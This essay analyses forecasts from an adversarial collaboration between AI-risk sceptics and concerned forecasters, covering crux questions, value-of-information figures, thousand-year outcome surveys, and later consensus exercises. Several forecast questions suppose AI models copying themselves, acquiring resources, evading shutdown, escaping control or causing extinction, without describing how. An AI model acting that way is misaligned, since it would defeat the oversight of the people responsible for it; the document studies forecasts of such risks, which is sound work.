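The best short-term crux was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". The table gives the forecasts of Blake and Yael (both aliases), the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use as their typical case.

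| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Yael's VOI is 0.0032. The maximum for anyone starting at 22.9% is 0.234, the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, so this question provides about 1.4% of the maximum.

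For the pair, *J* is 0.493 now, 0.696 after a yes and 0.401 after a no. The compromise probability of a yes is 22%, which gives an expected disagreement of 0.466, about 5% less than today. (Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7. They get that by taking 5.35% of the gap. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives a reduction of about 1.0.)

A yes would increase the disagreement between Blake and Yael. They converge only because a no is more likely and would make Yael less worried.

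Yael doesn't expect to converge at all, though. The expected gap is still 22.7 points at Yael's own 31.5%, and 20.9 at Blake's 15%. People with consistent forecasts can't expect their own probability to move in a particular direction, because if they did, they should move it now. One of the sceptics noticed this during the project. This sceptic had put the chance of a change of mind within seven years at about 50%, almost certainly towards a higher forecast, and so decided that the current forecast must be too low and raised it tenfold.

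The question should close 5% of the gap between Blake and Yael, all because they disagree about how likely a yes is. A question looks like a better crux when two people disagree more about this. Flint, a sceptic, gave a yes a 1% chance and Riley, who was concerned, gave it 55%, so the same question should close 23% of their gap.

### Few questions mattered to both groups

The next table gives medians for six of the 37 questions. "Value" is VOI as a share of the most a person could learn. The last column is the expected change in disagreement for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

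| Question (by 2030 unless stated) | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Value, concerned | Value, sceptics | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, get resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | −5.4% |
| Two major powers officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% | −2.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | −0.6% |
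| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0.00% | +1.6% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in one year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 8.93% | 0.02% | +5.3% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0.00% | +10.3% |

Among the questions with an answer by 2030, each group would learn most from finding out that people like themselves had changed their minds. The concerned group would learn a little if superforecasters became worried. The median sceptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers became less worried. (Participants probably weren't planning to copy anyone. They assumed that if people whose reasoning they trust had changed their minds, there would be good evidence behind it.)

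Six questions had no value as cruxes to the median person in either group. They included popular topics, such as whether US growth averages 4% or more and whether the US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment.

The sceptics' low starting point also limits how useful any question can be. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. Choosing the best question for each person separately helps somewhat. The median participant's best question was worth 5% of a perfect answer in the concerned group and nearly 10% among the sceptics.

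### More agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer on a broader question. At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or typical human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
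| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(These are medians of separate answers, so the columns don't add up.)

The two groups had different dangers in mind, at least for this century, as well as different dates. Low well-being accounts for about 6.5 of the sceptics' 7.6 percentage points before 2100, and all three kinds of extinction together account for less than 0.1. In the concerned group, the median forecast for AI intentionally causing extinction was 12% on its own. When a question covers both outcomes, someone who fears a miserable surveillance state and someone who fears the death of everyone can both answer "30 or 40%".

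Still, both groups thought "powerful AI" was likely by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people's thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. Several sceptics called their own risk estimates worryingly high. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never".

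### Structure or parameters?

Misunderstanding probably isn't the main explanation, because after the project both groups could list most of the other side's best arguments. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out one omission. The sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that *survival* requires many things to go right. This omission may be smaller than it looks, because the published evidence for that item is a remark by one participant.

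Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of the gap either. Swapping the two groups' published medians gives a rough check. For the question about dangerous capabilities, the sceptics' medians are a 1% chance of a yes, a 1% risk after a yes, and a 0.1% risk after a no, which together imply a risk of 0.11%. Using the concerned group's 25% chance of a yes instead raises this to 0.33%. Using the sceptics' 1% for the concerned group lowers that group's figure from 23.3% to 22.8%. Averaged over the two swaps, disagreement about the chance of a yes accounts for about 10% of the gap in logarithms and less than 2% in percentage points. Nearly all the rest comes from disagreement about what the risk would be once the answer was known.

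Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that part of the remaining disagreement comes from different starting assumptions about how fast the world changes. This difference can be expressed as a parameter, the number of years between powerful AI and AI that runs the world. But the groups expected different processes during those years. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and delays in adoption. Concerned participants expected AI to speed up AI research and saw no need for robots, since an AI could act through people or computer systems. The groups also started from different historical comparisons, the sceptics from the observation that big changes usually take a long time and the concerned group from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Choosing between those comparisons means choosing which causes to include in the model,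 so I would count most of this disagreement as structural.

The second explanation is that the groups set different burdens of proof. Sceptics thought a long chain of things must go wrong before humanity dies out, and that long chains rarely happen, while concerned participants thought a long chain of things must go right for humanity to survive. Teshi, one of the concerned participants, called these "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. Soares and Carlsmith argued over the same two lists. The lists differ in structure, but the choice between them matters mainly because it affects the numbers people give. One sceptic reported that answering Carlsmith's questions step by step gave a risk about a hundredth of the direct forecast.

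The underlying disagreement is about how far to trust theoretical arguments, which is neither structure nor a parameter in any model of AI. It resembles Lifland's allowance for unknown faults. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that concerned people use multi-step arguments because they are predicting a break with the past, while sceptics can point to the past. Another replied that this doesn't make such arguments more reliable, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough.

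The third explanation, that the important questions resolve slowly, accounts for why the disagreement lasts but not why it exists. Questions that resolve by 2030 cover seven of the 77 years in the forecast.

Other disagreements would fit into a shared model as parameters, such as how often AI develops goals that lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society responds. The study roughly indicates the size of one of these. The medians for the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years were 1% and 32%, a factor of 32 instead of well over 100. On a log scale, roughly a third of the gap therefore seems to depend on whether such a disaster would become permanent.

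The growth question shows how a single number can hide a structural disagreement. Ten participants thought growth above 15% would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower risk, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that such growth would require very powerful AI, and others that it would show people had managed to control AI. Both camps included people who thought the risk would be higher and people who thought it would be lower.

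### Objections to the design

The organisers chose people for disagreeing strongly, so the study can't show how divided experts are in general, and people with firm views may be unusually hard to persuade. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to understand the disagreement, not measure how common it is, and they kept the groups small so that participants could engage deeply. The small groups make most of the rankings fragile. When the researchers redrew the groups at random from the same 22 people, only a few questions stayed near the top, and the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise.

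The limited convergence is also less surprising given how other adversarial collaborations have turned out. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported that someone had, 24% reported no change, and 41% called it complicated. Scientific collaborations usually produce new data, whereas the 2023 participants had only each other's arguments and the news.

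A more serious problem is that participants considered the cruxes one at a time. If ten cruxes each independently closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40% of the original gap. The total would probably be lower because real cruxes overlap. If AI can evade shutdown, for example, it can probably also write and deploy better AI. But several alarming results together might change a sceptic's mind more than their separate effects suggest. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no forecasts for combinations of cruxes.

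They defend the focus on 2030 by arguing that early answers can act as warning signs. They added the growth question and the thousand-year survey to cover later events, and invited readers to propose better cruxes.

It isn't clear how far to trust the conditional forecasts either. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median forecast of the risk if the answer was yes was 37%. After about an hour on a slightly clarified version, it was 17%, with individual answers from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to change their views only a little, but several then lowered their forecasts because of the policy response that spring.

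Two people may also imagine different events that would make the answer to the same question yes. James, a sceptic, pointed out that an AI might only barely have the three dangerous capabilities. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong objected that, for models that run on specialised hardware, one version of the requirements would be far harder to meet than the others and comparable to work for a team of engineers. Someone imagining an AI that barely meets the requirements and someone imagining one that escapes from a government could give different conditional forecasts even if they agreed about both cases.

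### What has happened since

Most of the cruxes run until 2030, and even a spectacular answer may not change many minds. One question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or an open Hilbert or Millennium Prize problem.

The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group had, at 20% against 10%. It was one of the most striking events on the list of questions, but the 22 participants' conditional forecasts imply that it should hardly change their estimates of the risk. The concerned group's median risk was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't.

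Another crux was whether an AI in 2030 would forecast more accurately than the median of ten superforecasters. The concerned group put the probability at 33% and the sceptics at 19%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that AI would match the best human forecasters in about six months, and a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating it.

By mid-2025, 38 of the original tournament's questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models beat expectations on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks. Experts had given these outcomes probabilities of 21.4%,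 25% and 43.5%, according to a Forecasting Research Institute post. Across the AI outcomes that occurred, the average probability was 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

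This is evidence against the superforecasters' estimates of how fast AI would develop. It should matter to a sceptic like James, who said the risk would look substantially different over the following few centuries because AI would have had time to develop. It matters less to a sceptic who already expected powerful AI this century but doubts it would want to kill anyone. It also doesn't directly vindicate the concerned group, most of whom the organisers recruited from outside the tournament.

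### Less formal exercises

In 2025, forecasters with opposing views tried something simpler than scoring cruxes, which was to write down what they agreed on. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen had described AI taking over AI research within a few years in *AI 2027*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. All five then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed on these points, among others:

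- AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, but strong AGI in the near future would not be one.
- AI will soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks and may still fail at mundane tasks.
- Strong AGI may not arrive this decade, but AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
- Nobody has solved alignment, and AI shouldn't control critical systems.
- Governments should build the capacity to follow AI development, and companies should be more transparent.
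- A secret, self-accelerating burst of AI progress inside a company would be bad.

They still disagree about whether AI will transform the world within about a decade. Because they share a conditional forecast of what strong AGI would do, much of their argument is about when it will arrive. That depends on the structural question of whether automating AI research would sharply accelerate progress or other bottlenecks would keep it gradual.

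The policy points show that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on a forecast. One sceptic in the 2023 study similarly argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same response as a 25% chance.

Erdil and Matthew Barnett started with more in common, since both worked on the growth model *GATE*. On an Epoch AI podcast in 2025, they discussed why Erdil nevertheless expected AGI later than Barnett did.

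Liv Boeree has tried another format, the "anti-debate", with Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball. After arguing about whether governments should regulate advanced AI now, each had to make the best case for the other's view, attack their own, and try to reconcile the two. Boeree then asked viewers whom they had found more compelling. Asking Kokotajlo and Ball for the same conditional forecasts before and after the anti-debate would be a better way to learn where they disagree.
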